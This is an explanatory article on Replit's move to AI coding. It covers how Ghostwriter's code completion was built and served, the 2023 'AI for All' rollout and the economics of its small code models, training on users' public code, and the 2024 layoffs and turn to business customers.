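# Replit's turn to AI coding: Ghostwriter, "AI for All" and the 2024 layoffs

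## Replit before AI, and how Ghostwriter worked in 2022

Replit is an American software company whose website lets people write and run programs in a browser. Amjad Masad, a programmer from Amman, Jordan, started it in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh, and is its chief executive. Between 2022 and 2024, the company rebuilt its product around artificial intelligence. It began selling Ghostwriter, an AI coding assistant, in October 2022, gave AI features to all its users a year later, and cut staff in May 2024 while shifting its focus to business customers.

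Replit is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers write, run and correct code. Most IDEs had to be installed, which was often the hardest part for a beginner. In an interview for Contrary Research's *Replit* (2022), Masad traced the idea to studying computer science in Jordan, where a Java course required downloading and configuring a gigabyte of software before writing any code. Masad built a web page with a text box and a run button. At first it handled only JavaScript, the language that browsers run natively. Other languages followed around 2011, after Masad and a friend used a Mozilla research project to translate Python's interpreter into JavaScript. The name comes from "read–eval–print loop", the cycle in which a computer reads a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next command.

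The site mainly drew learners and hobbyists. In 2018 it added Multiplayer, which let several people edit and run the same program through a shared link. Albergotti (2023), in *Startup Replit launches a ChatGPT-like bot for coders*, likened the result to Google Docs for developers and put the site's users at 20 million. Masad's stated mission was to bring "the next billion software creators" online. He justified this in Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers* by arguing that programming had become harder over the years for no good reason. As a teenager, he could build an application and its database in Visual Basic and sell it as a single file, whereas a newcomer to modern web development might spend days on setup alone.

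### From GPT-2 to a paid product

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, and since code is text, it can learn to write code too. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Engineers usually measure its size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

Masad had been waiting for something like this. In a 2020 post on its blog, Replit said a 2012 paper, *On the Naturalness of Software*, had first interested him in the idea. The paper described a respectable autocomplete engine built from n-grams, which are little more than counts of which words tend to follow which. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could, to some extent, continue a piece of code. In a 2023 talk for AI Engineer, Masad recalled the company concluding that "we better be part of it", but GPT-2 was still too weak to build on. GPT-3, released in 2020, could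 write code in response to a plain request.

Replit's first experiments with GPT-3 were for beginners. One was a "code oracle" that answered questions about a program, such as what it does, what type a variable has and how to improve it. Another fixed unclosed brackets and missing quotation marks, small errors that leave beginners stuck and sometimes make them quit. In the post, Masad expected the word "coding" to disappear eventually, though probably not soon, and told readers to keep learning to code because little would change in the short term. In a 2026 Platformer interview, *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he recalled writing in 2020 that "we're on the verge of solving programming". If he meant this post, he remembered it as bolder than it was.

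A year later Replit released Explain Code, a beta feature that used OpenAI's code model Codex. A user highlighted some JavaScript or Python, clicked a button and got an explanation in English, then told Replit whether the explanation was good.

Replit's *Ghostwriter AI & Complete Code Beta* (7 September 2022) announced the larger launch. Ghostwriter was a set of AI features, many of which subscribers to the paid Hacker plan already had. The main one, Complete Code, was in closed beta, and Replit expected to keep it there for a few months. LogRocket, a software company that reviewed the product on its blog, dates the public, paid release to 31 October 2022, less than two months after the announcement. Reza Shabani, then Replit's head of AI, said in Latent Space's 2023 podcast *Training a SOTA Code LLM in 1 week and Quantifying the Vibes* that the first version shipped in August 2022. Shabani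 may have meant the alpha version, since the September announcement quotes alpha users.

In early 2023, the software comparison site SaaSworthy listed Ghostwriter at $10 a month or 1,000 Cycles (Replit's digital credits), with no free plan. Replit had hoped in September 2022 to make it more affordable than other products on the market, but a later Replit help page listed its main rival, GitHub Copilot, at $10 a month too.

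### How Complete Code worked

Complete Code provided code completion, suggesting the next words or lines as a person typed. The person could accept the suggestion or keep typing. On a phone, users accepted suggestions by swiping right. Replit built the feature on CodeGen, an openly released model that Salesforce had trained on public code.

CodeGen's problem was latency, the delay between a request to a model and its answer. Masad told Contrary Research that a full completion at first took more than ten seconds, by which time most people would have typed the line themselves. Replit also wanted the feature to work on phones with poor connections, where delays add up. Models like CodeGen generate one token at a time, and each token requires a new pass through all the model's parameters, so the wait grows with the size of the model and the length of the suggestion.

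Replit cut the model's size by distillation, in which engineers train a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student usually learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If a line of Python begins `for i in`, an ordinary model learns only from the word that comes next in the training text. The teacher might give `range` a 70% chance, `items` 10%, and thousands of other tokens a tiny chance each. The student learns to reproduce all these probabilities, which carry far more information per example than the single right answer, so it can come closer to the teacher's performance than its size would suggest. Replit said its teacher had 2 billion parameters and its student roughly 1 billion. It gave no figure for how much quality the student lost.

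Replit also sped up the software around the model. It converted CodeGen to run on FasterTransformer, an Nvidia library that generates tokens with much less wasted time and memory than general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch. Triton, Nvidia's inference server, received requests and passed them to the model. By Masad's account, three or four people did the work in a room, week by week. They first rewrote the code in C++, then added streaming (explained below) and batching, which means running several requests through the processor together. Replit took about eight weeks to go from finding CodeGen to putting it in front of users.

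Replit announced a median response time under 400 milliseconds, and by December Masad put the median at 350 milliseconds for the first line of a completion. The ten-second figure for the original CodeGen was for a full completion, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even taken at face value, they imply a speed-up of about thirty times, well short of the "two orders of magnitude" that Masad said the team needed. The median also doesn't show how long the slower half of requests took. Still, a person can use suggestions while typing if they arrive in under half a second, and the original CodeGen was too slow for that.

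Some techniques in the announcement were still plans. Replit was only exploring quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Storing a billion parameters at 8 bits each instead of 16 cuts the memory they fill from about 2 gigabytes to 1 and halves the data the processor has to move for every token. The rounding can make the model worse, but Replit expected little loss. LogRocket's review, written after the paid release, still listed quantization as future work. Replit also planned to train the model further on open-source code and to use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, with signals such as whether the code passes its tests.

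In its most interesting plan, Replit hoped to train models on records of how programmers edit code. CodeGen only wrote forwards from the cursor, whereas programmers also go back to add, rename and delete things. Researchers elsewhere had begun to address this by splitting a block of code into a beginning, a middle and an end, hiding the middle and training a model to fill it in. Replit thought it had better material. Its editor already recorded each change as it happened, to keep several people's typing in sync, so the company had real histories of how programs were written, including the mistakes. None of this was in the 2022 product, and Replit's own models came only the following year.

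### Why a correct suggestion could still break the code

Replit wrote that getting the model right was only half the battle, and its best example is a function that checks whether a number is odd. The programmer has typed the opening line of the function. The editor already holds the closing line, `}, []);`, and the cursor sits on the empty line in between. The model proposes a sensible body for the function and then, since functions have to end somehow, the closing line as well. An editor that simply pasted all of this in would produce:

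```
const isOdd = useCallback(function isOdd(n) {
  return n % 2 === 1;   // from the model
}, []);                 // also from the model
}, []);                 // already in the file
```

The last line now closes a function that is no longer open, so the program will not run. Every line the model wrote was reasonable, but it probably worked only from the text before the cursor and so could not account for what came after.

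To fix this, Replit's editor compared the suggestion with the surrounding code before showing it. It matched spaces, indentation and features of the abstract syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts, such as a statement inside a function. The editor then dropped whatever the file already contained, leaving only the `return` line. It did not check whether the code was right, so the programmer still had to. The code here is slightly wrong because `-3 % 2` gives -1 in JavaScript, so the function would report that -3 is not odd.

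Brackets caused a related problem. When a person types an opening bracket, many editors add the closing one automatically. If the model's suggestion then continues past the closing bracket, the editor has to split it, putting one part before the existing bracket and the rest after it. People also kept typing while a suggestion was on the screen. If what they typed matched the suggestion, the editor hid the matching part and restored it if they pressed backspace.

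Models of this size also produced suggestions that were useless, repetitive or wrong. Replit ran each suggestion through hand-written rules that could discard, shorten or alter it. It planned to add a learned filter that would predict which suggestions users were likely to accept. Acceptance is easy to measure because every user supplies the data by using the tool, but it reflects what looks helpful at the moment of typing, so a plausible mistake can score well.

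Streaming reduced the remaining wait. The editor showed each line of a suggestion as it arrived, rather than waiting for the model to finish. The model ran no faster, but users could start reading almost at once, and often the first line was all they wanted. This is also why Masad quoted the time to the first line.

### A society of models

Only Complete Code ran on the small distilled model. Replit described Ghostwriter as "a society of models" and chose the model for each feature mostly by how long users would be willing to wait.

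For search, Replit adapted CodeBERT, an existing model that turns text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Replit trained CodeBERT further so that an English description and the code that fits it had similar embeddings. A user could then type what the code should do and get the closest matches from open-source code, even if they shared no words with the query. Because the search box was inside the editor, Replit could add the user's own code to the query, so someone already working with a particular library would get results that suited it.

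Replit used OpenAI for explaining code because the task needed the strongest model available. Generate Code, which wrote whole files or programs from a description, needed models with more than 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of the one behind Complete Code. Transform Code, which rewrote existing code on request, also used very large models. Users who clicked "Generate" had chosen to wait, and Masad mentioned waits of thirty seconds.

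An audience member at the Contrary Research interview asked why Replit had not simply used OpenAI's models for everything. Masad first answered that the company suffered from "not invented here", the habit of distrusting other people's technology, then gave two better reasons. Interactive features needed a speed that Replit could reach only by controlling the whole system, and the company was good at running cheap computing at scale. Ghostwriter then had about 5,000 weekly users, more than 1,000 of them paying by Masad's count, and its in-house part ran on three GPUs, the processors that do a model's arithmetic. Those users were not all typing at once, so the figure is a poor guide to peak load, but it suggests that one more user of Complete Code cost Replit very little.

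### Copilot, and the promise of free AI

Ghostwriter competed with Copilot, from Microsoft's GitHub, which completed code with OpenAI's Codex. Replit called Ghostwriter the fastest in the world. It cited its median response time and a remark from an alpha user, who thought Ghostwriter was at least twice as fast as Copilot and perhaps three times. Replit published no Copilot timings for comparison, and LogRocket, which repeated the claim, called it a rumour. A small model that does little besides complete lines could well have been quicker than Codex, but the evidence that Ghostwriter was faster was an impression from people Replit had picked to test it.

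Apart from speed, the two products differed most in where they worked. Copilot plugged into several editors that professionals already used, including Visual Studio Code and Neovim, while Ghostwriter worked only inside Replit. A company developer with an established setup would have to switch to Replit to use it. But a student already on Replit, perhaps on a phone, had nothing to install, and Copilot had no real equivalent. The design therefore suited Replit's existing audience, though that audience wasn't known for paying $10 a month.

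Replit seems to have seen this from the start. In its September 2022 announcement, it said it planned to sell Ghostwriter as a paid extra but eventually aimed to make Replit "AI-powered by default and freely available to everyone", as it had done with Multiplayer. It set no date and did not explain how it would pay for the computing. In October 2023, Replit turned on code completion by default for 23 million developers, including those on the free plan.

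## How Replit made AI a standard feature in 2023

Replit released a chatbot, Ghostwriter Chat, in beta on 15 February 2023, almost eight months before that switch. It worked much like ChatGPT but was built into the editor. Subscribers could ask how to do something, or ask for a function, and get an explanation or a block of code.

Ghostwriter Chat collected users' code for them, whereas people who used ChatGPT for programming had to paste theirs in piece by piece. Because a language model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, Replit capped each message at 500 characters, dropped the oldest parts of the conversation and favoured the files the user was editing or had just edited, assuming that people mostly ask about whatever they are stuck on. The team began building the feature during a company hack week in January and took six to eight weeks in all.

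Chat also included a debugger. When a program printed an error, the debugger automatically offered an explanation and corrected code, so the user no longer had to copy the message into a search engine. Copilot did not yet have chat or a debugger like this. "There's definitely a race between us and Microsoft," Masad told Albergotti, predicting that Replit would get there first and Microsoft would probably copy it. One beta user, a 21-year-old developer in Phoenix, said the code worked as written about 70% of the time. Masad's larger goal was a "completely autonomous" AI coder that people could treat like a human software engineer, and he wanted an early version within a year. Replit released one, Replit Agent, nineteen months later, in September 2024.

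The obvious worry was that AI would write code that looked correct but had flaws. Albergotti cited researchers who had found security vulnerabilities in 40% of the code that OpenAI's Codex generated. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned AI-written answers in December 2022 because so many looked right but were wrong. The 40% figure was not for Ghostwriter, but Replit used OpenAI's models for some features, and its own completion model was trained on the same kind of public code.

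The problem was worse for beginners, who made up much of Replit's audience. Michele Catasta, who joined from Google in 2023 to run Replit's AI work, conceded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Replit's VP of AI, Michele Catasta, on Artificial Developer Intelligence* that an experienced programmer can find a way out of a bug that GPT-4 introduces, but someone who has written little code can't. Replit's plan was to have the AI run its own code, read the errors and try again until the program worked. That should catch crashes but few security holes, because a program with a security hole usually runs without errors.

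### Google and the April funding round

In the spring, Replit announced a partnership with Google Cloud. Replit's users would get Google's large general-purpose models through Ghostwriter, and Google's developers would get Replit's editor. Replit also depended on Google's infrastructure. Catasta called Replit a very resource-intensive company that could not have provided computing to millions of people on its own.

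On 25 April, Replit (2023) announced that it had raised $97.4 million at a valuation of $1.16 billion, including the new money. The growth fund of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led the round. Earlier investments also converted into shares, including those of more than 2,500 users who had invested through a 2022 crowdfunding campaign. In *There’s a new AI unicorn that will make coders faster*, Albergotti (2023) reported that the valuation was 50% higher than the previous one and that Replit had 85 employees.

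Replit was earning money from computing power and from "bounties", paid jobs that companies posted for its users, but Masad said it was still in growth mode. Six months before Replit gave AI to everyone, he already wanted the investment to attract larger customers and make Replit a place for "production-ready, mission-critical applications".

### The terms of "AI for All"

On 9 October 2023, according to VentureBeat, Replit enabled code completion and what it called code assistance by default for 23 million developers. Free users got its "basic AI features", while Pro subscribers kept exclusive access to the advanced features and the most powerful models. Ben's Bites' *Replit AI is for everyone* cites Masad as saying that the strongest of these models was GPT-4. Replit also renamed Ghostwriter to Replit AI.

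In a post the next day, Replit described Replit AI as free for all users, without the qualification, and put its community at more than 25 million. In the Google announcement, it had claimed more than 20 million developers but only "millions" on the platform each month, so both totals almost certainly count accounts rather than active programmers. By the end of the year, Replit had moved its Hacker and Pro subscribers to a single plan, Replit Core, sold at a promotional $120 a year, half the normal price (Replit, 2023).

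Masad announced the change at the AI Engineer Summit, a conference for people who build software with AI. *Building AI For All* (Masad and Catasta, 2023) gives the reasoning. Masad first argued for equal access. Given Replit's mission, he did not want a world in which some developers had Ghostwriter and others didn't, and he expected the gap between them to grow. He said the move from punch cards to typed code had made programmers at least ten times as productive, while AI had so far made some people perhaps 50% to 100% more productive. Over the next decade, he thought AI could make programmers ten, a hundred or even a thousand times as productive.

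Masad's second argument, about design, was that AI should be part of every interaction a programmer has with the product, and on from the start. He thought companies were taking the wrong approach by making tools such as Ghostwriter and Copilot add-ons and "giving cute names" to them. Replit had set a precedent around 2017 or 2018, when it gave every account IntelliSense, the hints and error checks that professional editors offer, even though this used a great deal of processor time and memory.

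The access argument only partly fits the October terms. Free users got fast completion, but they still had to pay for the models that could draft a whole program from a description, which matter most to people who can't yet code. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was advising a company that taught people with no programming experience to build software on Replit. He said these learners often left the site to get a first draft from GPT-4, which free completion would not have replaced, then returned to Replit's tools for smaller changes.

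The design argument is stronger. Beginners are unlikely to seek out a paid extra that is hard to understand until they try it. Replit also stood to gain, because it compared models by how often users accepted their suggestions, and turning on code completion for everyone gave it far more of that data.

### Why a small model made it affordable

Masad told the audience that Replit would be "burning as much GPU as we're burning CPU", and asked them to pray for the company. Catasta had explained in the earlier interview that AI is expensive to train and especially expensive to serve to many users. He still expected costs to fall far enough for everyone to have some basic features.

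Replit kept its model small to reduce the cost of running it. Generating one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 3.3 billion parameters needs about a thirtieth as much computation as one with 100 billion. In an April 2023 post, Replit gave three reasons for training its own models: tailoring them to its users, depending less on a few suppliers, and reducing costs. It wanted a student coding on a phone in India to have the same AI as a professional in Silicon Valley, and large commercial models were too expensive for that.

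Replit trained two code models from scratch in 2023, whereas its 2022 system had adapted a model from Salesforce. It announced the first, replit-code-v1-3b, in April. Databricks, which sells the training platform, says in its customer story *Empowering the next billion software creators* that Replit got its full allocation of 256 GPUs only a week before the launch and had time for a single "YOLO" run, which worked. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, tried the model and wrote in *replit-code-v1-3b* that he thought it was good enough to power a Copilot-style editor on a person's own computer.

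Replit released the second model, replit-code-v1.5-3b, with AI for All. The figures below come from the model cards, the technical descriptions Replit published with each model, except for the last ratio, which is calculated by division.

| | replit-code-v1-3b | replit-code-v1.5-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Different tokens in the training data | 175 billion | about 200 billion |
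| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 |
| Total training tokens | 525 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 195 | about 300 |
| Programming and markup languages | 20 | 30 |
| Nvidia GPUs used in training | 256 A100s | 128 H100s |

The ratio of 300 tokens per parameter was unusually high. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that about 20 tokens per parameter produced the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. Replit trained its 3.3-billion-parameter model on fifteen times the roughly 66 billion tokens this rule would suggest.

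Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Replit's run took about 2 × 10²² operations. With the same computation, Replit could have followed the Chinchilla rule and trained a model of about 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. The larger model would probably have been better, but it would have needed about four times as much computation for every token it handled, for as long as Replit used it. The Chinchilla rule counts only the computation used in training. Catasta described Replit's choice as spending more on training to pay less, and wait less, when the model was used.

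This made sense for a company with so many users. By a rough calculation, assuming two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model would use as much computation handling about 3 trillion tokens as it did in training. If every request filled the model's 4,096-token limit, that would take some 730 million requests, or about 32 for each of the 23 million accounts. Someone coding with completion on can trigger 32 requests in an afternoon.

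Replit did not have a trillion tokens of suitable code. It started from The Stack, a public collection of code whose licences allow reuse, and filtered out files that were machine-generated, broken or otherwise not worth imitating. Catasta relied on a 2023 paper, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which found that a model learns nearly as much from repeating good data four or five times as from the same amount of new data. Replit could therefore discard mediocre code and train on the rest five times.

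Shortly before the talk, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had argued that it was pointless to work on small models with a limited number of GPUs. Catasta admitted that this had made the team wonder if it was wasting its time, but he replied that Replit wanted speed more than benchmark scores. The company aimed to return 95% of completions in under 250 milliseconds, a stricter standard than the median it had quoted in 2022. The model could generate more than 200 tokens a second, or about 50 in that time, enough for a few lines of code.

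To serve everyone, Replit also had to handle sudden spikes in traffic. Its engineers had cut the time needed to start another copy of the model from eighteen minutes, too long to help during a spike, to two. Catasta said they switched on completion for all users while Masad was still on stage or just after. In its written announcement, however, Replit promised to roll out the new model gradually over the following days, so on 9 October most people were presumably still getting suggestions from the older one.

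### Checking the talk against the model card

The model card confirms the model's size, the trillion tokens and the five passes. It also lists 128 H100 GPUs, the same number Catasta gave VentureBeat, which a transcript of the talk garbles as "twenty-eight". The card doesn't give a training time, but Catasta's figure of a week is plausible. Performing 2 × 10²² operations on 128 chips in seven days requires about 260 trillion operations per second from each chip. That is roughly a quarter of an H100's rated peak, and training runs always fall well short of the peak. The card doesn't include the 250-millisecond target or any test scores.

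Catasta was proudest of a score of about 36% on HumanEval, a 2021 test in which a model writes short Python functions from English descriptions and a program runs them to see if they work. A second version of the model, which Replit had trained further on its users' public code, solved that share of the problems on the first attempt. This version also beat Meta's Code Llama 7B, a model twice its size, in nearly every language tested, while the openly released version only came close.

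Catasta had worked at Google on PaLM-Coder, which got the same score in early 2022 with 540 billion parameters, over 160 times as many as Replit's model. The comparison shows how fast small models were improving, though PaLM was a general language model and Replit's only handled code. Leading models now solve almost the entire test.

### Training on users' code

The extra training data came from public projects on Replit. Catasta first put it at 200 billion tokens, then described 30 billion tokens repeated three times, or 90 billion in total. The 200 billion figure may have been a slip, since it matches the size of the main dataset. The data suited the purpose because most of Replit's users write Python or JavaScript, and the newest code was only a few weeks old, so the model could suggest libraries that had just become popular.

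Replit could use this code because it places every public project under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Unlike other open-source licences such as the GPL, the MIT licence does not require people who build on the code to share their work on the same terms. Replit's *Copyright law in the age of AI* called the early decision to use this licence sensible in ways the company could not have predicted. Replit said it removed email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys before training, and would use private projects only with their authors' permission.

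Replit also wrote that users could remix public projects "without any restrictions at all", which isn't quite right. The licence text in Replit's *Licensing information* has one condition, that copies or substantial portions must include the copyright notice. A model that reproduced a long stretch of someone's program as a suggestion would normally leave the notice out. In 2023, it was unsettled whether that broke the licence. Programmers had brought a class action against Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI over Copilot, alleging "software piracy on an unprecedented scale", and one defence was that people who had published their code openly could not show any loss.

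No similar protest against Replit seems to have attracted attention. Its legal position was stronger than GitHub's, since all its public projects carried the same permissive licence. But users had consented less clearly than the licence suggested. Replit supposed that few of them gave much thought to copyright, and many had published their projects before anyone talked of training models on them. Adding a different licence file to a public project made no difference, so the only way to keep code out was to make the project private. That may have required a paid account, since Replit's *January 09, 2026* (2026), a list of product changes, includes private apps for free accounts among the new features. If free users could not make their projects private in 2023, those who received free AI were also supplying its training data and could not decline without paying.

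The terms have since broadened. ConductAtlas' *Public app content used for AI training* (2026) quotes a clause that lets Replit train language models on public apps even after a user's agreement with the company ends. Replit says in *Model Improvement* that it also uses prompts and the AI's responses. Pro users can opt out, and Replit does not train on Enterprise customers' content.

### How much of the AI was Replit's own

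VentureBeat reported in October 2023 that Replit's AI features used open-source technology that Replit had built, rather than wrapping another company's model. Catasta made a narrower claim on stage, that the code completion feature ran on Replit's own model, and the evidence supports it.

Replit also relied on other companies' models. Pro users' most powerful model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and the Google partnership brought Google's models into Ghostwriter. Replit's engineers had designed Chat to work with "any number of models and APIs" (connections to models that other companies run). Albergotti had described the chatbot as trained by Replit, but the launch post included praise from an OpenAI vice-president and did not mention a Replit chat model. Replit did not say which model answered free users' questions after October.

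As in 2022, Replit used its own small model for completion and other companies' large models where people would wait longer. Completion was the cheaper part of the service, while the part that relied on outside models was improving fastest. Replit later stopped building its own models.

In August 2026 Replit introduced Free Mode, which lets people chat and do simple tasks without using their paid allowance. It runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026) called the cost of models one of the last barriers to making software creation widely accessible. Fortune's *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new Free Mode subscription tier* (2026) reported that users still needed a subscription of at least $20 a month. However, Replit's *Get the most out of Free Mode* includes the free Starter plan, with limits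 that vary by plan.

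## The May 2024 layoffs and the turn to business customers

Replit laid off 30 employees seven months after it made AI available to everyone. Masad told the staff in an email, which he then posted on X. VentureBeat quotes him calling the decision difficult but "necessary to ensure the long-term success of our company and our mission".

SiliconANGLE's *Cloud developer tools startup Replit lays off 20% of its workforce* (2024) reports that the 30 laid-off employees received four months' severance pay and kept their laptops, and that Masad waived the vesting cliff on their stock options. Employees usually earn their options over several years, but the cliff means they get none until they complete their first year. Replit had only 85 employees in April 2023, so many of its staff in May 2024 must have been fairly new, and the waiver probably saved some of those laid off from leaving with no options.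 Options in a private company are hard to turn into cash, but in November 2023 Replit had offered current and former employees $20 million in total for their holdings, according to *The Pulse #94* (2024), an issue of Gergely Orosz's newsletter for software engineers.

Masad did not say which departments or roles he was cutting. SiliconANGLE wrote that it was unclear whether Replit intended to replace workers with AI, and no later report shows that it did. Replit's tools could hardly have done workers' jobs in May 2024, four months before the release of Replit Agent.

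### How many people left

Most reports put the cut at about 20% of the staff, which would mean Replit had employed about 150 people. Outside databases had higher totals, and Masad later gave a lower one in an interview: "We were 130, now we're about 65" (Albergotti, 2025, *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will*). He did not make clear whether the 130 included the people he had dismissed. The table shows what each figure implies, including how many more people must have left by January 2025, net of any new hires.

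| Staff before the layoffs | Where the figure comes from | Share dismissed | Further net departures by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Masad, if he was counting from before the layoffs | 23% | 35 |
| 150 | Implied by a cut of exactly 20% | 20% | 55 |
| 160 | Masad, if he was counting from after the layoffs | 19% | 65 |
| 170 | PitchBook, cited by SiliconANGLE | 18% | 75 |
| 180 | LinkedIn, cited by VentureBeat | 17% | 85 |

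A total of about 160 employees fits the evidence best. The 30 people laid off would then be just under 20% of staff, and the total is consistent with Masad's remark that Replit "lost half of the team" as more people left after the layoffs. LinkedIn totals also tend to be too high, because people are slow to update their profiles after leaving a job.

By any of these figures, more people left after the layoffs than were laid off. Masad explained that he had put the company's best people into an "Agent Task Force", and that those outside it were demoralised after the layoffs and felt they weren't working on anything important. This is the chief executive's account, and there seems to be no independent reporting on why people quit. *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* (Albergotti, 2025) notes that Replit had also moved its headquarters out of San Francisco in April. The move may have led a few more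 people to leave. By January 2025 the company was smaller than it had been at its April 2023 funding round.

### Was it about AI?

VentureBeat presented the layoffs as part of an aggressive pivot to AI. Its main evidence was a line it attributed to the layoff email, in which Masad wrote that AI needed to be "infused in every programming interaction". Masad had said almost exactly this on stage in October 2023, when he announced AI for All. The wording in the transcript of his talk with Catasta differs from VentureBeat's version by one preposition. Masad could have reused the line in the email, but it is far more likely that VentureBeat mixed up its quotations.

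That also makes a second quotation doubtful. According to VentureBeat, Masad wrote that Replit was in the business of "selling a dream" rather than selling AI. SiliconANGLE attributes the same words to the email, but it may have copied them from VentureBeat. They sound more like Masad speaking than like a layoff notice, and they could also date from 2023. Neither outlet quotes anything else from the email that connects the layoffs with AI.

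Masad's later account is better evidence for a connection. In January 2025 he told Albergotti that Replit had grown big and its culture "a little slow, a little soft", so he had set up the task force to build software from plain-language requests. He then went straight on to the layoffs, as if both were part of one reorganisation. But the task force's product was a hit by the time he said this, and he may have been tempted to describe the whole year as leading up to it, even though in May 2024 he didn't know whether such a product would work.

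Reporters at the time mostly described a change in Replit's target customers. The Information, a technology news site, reported in a 16 May headline that Replit was shifting to selling to companies. A week later, Orosz reported that Replit was turning from the "next billion software creators" to "knowledge workers" and the "Fortune 500", the largest American companies by revenue.

The two explanations overlap, since most of what Replit wanted to sell to companies was AI. But the move towards business customers is much better documented before the layoffs, and Replit had already launched a new product and ended an old one as part of it.

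### Replit Teams

Replit announced the new product, Replit Teams, on 2 April 2024 at its annual Developer Day in San Francisco. Altunyan, in *Replit Developer Day recap*, called it the company's "biggest evolution yet". Replit Teams let colleagues work on the same software at once while an AI agent found mistakes and proposed fixes, which the programmer accepted or rejected. Masad told Albergotti (2024), in *Replit launches new product in race for AI coding assistants*, that "our agents will require no prompting".

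The agent ran on Code Repair, a model with 7 billion parameters, about twice as many as the one behind code completion. It handled 20 common types of the errors that editors underline as a person types, such as undefined variables. By Replit's count, these types made up 60% of all such errors. According to Altunyan, Code Repair beat GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then two of the strongest models available, on both real errors from Replit and problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. A small model trained for one narrow task can outperform such models on that task without being better at programming overall.

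Teams also let the AI search a company's own code. With retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the passages. Someone who asks how the company's payment system handles refunds can get an answer based on that system's code, which the model would never have seen in training.

The administrative features probably mattered as much to a corporate buyer. Replit promised controls over who could see and change each project, a single bill for the whole team, and deployments (running applications) that any member could manage. Orosz had heard from the chief executive of a fast-growing company who used Replit to build prototypes in a few hours when the engineers said they needed weeks. The executive still couldn't roll it out to the rest of the company because it was a "hobbyist product" that lacked the features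 a business needs.

Replit had tried selling to companies before. After six months of private testing, it had released Teams Pro, which it described as "Replit for work", for uses such as prototypes, job interviews and private code sharing. By his account, Masad had wanted since at least 2018 to make Replit a tool that developers would use every day for paid work.

Teams can't have been earning much at the time of the layoffs. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Browser-based IDE startup Replit debuts generative AI coding assistant* (2024) described access to the beta as very limited, and the general release came only in July. Masad had told Albergotti that big companies were asking for the product, and First Round Review (2024), a magazine published by an investment firm, later named Coinbase, Asana and Google as customers. Google was also Replit's cloud supplier and AI partner, so it is weaker evidence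 of outside demand than the other two.

Masad told First Round Review that he expected people to start using Replit on their own and then bring it to work. After the Agent launch, he widened the intended audience to "citizen developers", including product managers, designers and data scientists, so Replit could sell to companies without having to sell to their programmers. Teams lasted less than two years after its general release. Replit's *What's new* (2026) announced that it was being replaced by a Pro plan, which covers up to 15 people without charging for each one.

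### The end of the school product

Six months before the layoffs, Replit had started to drop users who didn't pay. Teachers had been among its most loyal users, and in early 2022 it made Teams for Education, its classroom product, free for all teachers. Students could work on a program together, and the software could check their answers. Replit said it wanted to reach every learner, "whether their school has a big budget or none at all".

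On 14 November 2023, five weeks after AI for All, Replit notified users that it was ending the product. Teachers could not create new classes from the next day, and Replit would remove the product and delete the data on 1 August 2024. It promised them a kit for saving their material first. Masad acknowledged that the decision would hurt but said the product was no longer economically viable, according to Slashdot's *CS Teachers Panic as Replit Pulls the Plug on Educational IDE*, which excerpts a report in The Register. One teacher told The Register that they knew of no other service offering online coding with instant assessment.

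Meyer is harsher in *Replit's Existential Problem*. He began teaching computer science in 2021, used Replit in every class, and now runs a competing platform for schools. He says it was catastrophic for teachers when Replit turned on AI for students who were supposed to be learning to write code themselves, and he objects strongly to the deletion of teachers' work. But he concedes that a platform for teaching programming is "not a billion-dollar business" and that he doesn't know what else Replit should have done, apart from keeping the data.

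Masad told First Round Review that he saw education as a "stepping stone" and had charged schools for it reluctantly, because he needed the money to make Replit accessible to everyone. By late 2023 the school product was free and no longer provided that money.

In January 2024, Replit also began charging individual users for any computing beyond their plan's allowance. Replit Core subscribers got $8 of credit a month towards hosting and could set a spending limit.

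### How much free AI added to the strain

Orosz thought the turn to business customers made sense. He argued that AI is expensive to build and run, and that consumers are unlikely to pay more for a product because it has AI in it. To have any chance of a profit, Replit needed to sell to professionals, who would pay more. He thought it made little sense to pursue a billion creators if the company might not survive, and that Replit could return to them once it had a sound business. He expected other AI startups with consumer products to turn to business customers too.

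In April 2024 Tome, which made an AI tool for presentations, had already decided to concentrate on the sales teams that paid for it. Albergotti (2024) reported in *AI startup Tome makes cuts in pursuit of new focus* that the company was laying off about 20% of its 59 employees, including people who had worked mainly on the free product, and hiring staff to sell to businesses. Replit cut about the same share of its staff a month later, though Masad never said whether he chose the 30 employees on similar grounds.

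Free AI must have cost Replit something, but it can't have been the main reason the company was losing money. Sacra's *Replit at $70M ARR* estimates that Replit's annualised revenue (current revenue projected over twelve months) was $2.7 million in April 2024. If its roughly 160 employees cost an average of $200,000 a year each, a plausible guess for the San Francisco area, they cost $32 million a year in total, about twelve times the company's revenue. At that average, the 30 dismissals would have saved $6 million a year.

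The cost of free code completion is harder to estimate. At Ghostwriter's 2022 ratio of three GPUs to about 5,000 weekly users, a million weekly users would need 600 GPUs. At $2 an hour each, those would cost about $10.5 million a year. The true figure was probably much lower, because a fleet of three GPUs has to keep a lot of capacity in reserve and Replit had since made its software more efficient. But even a fifth of that sum would have used up most of Replit's revenue.

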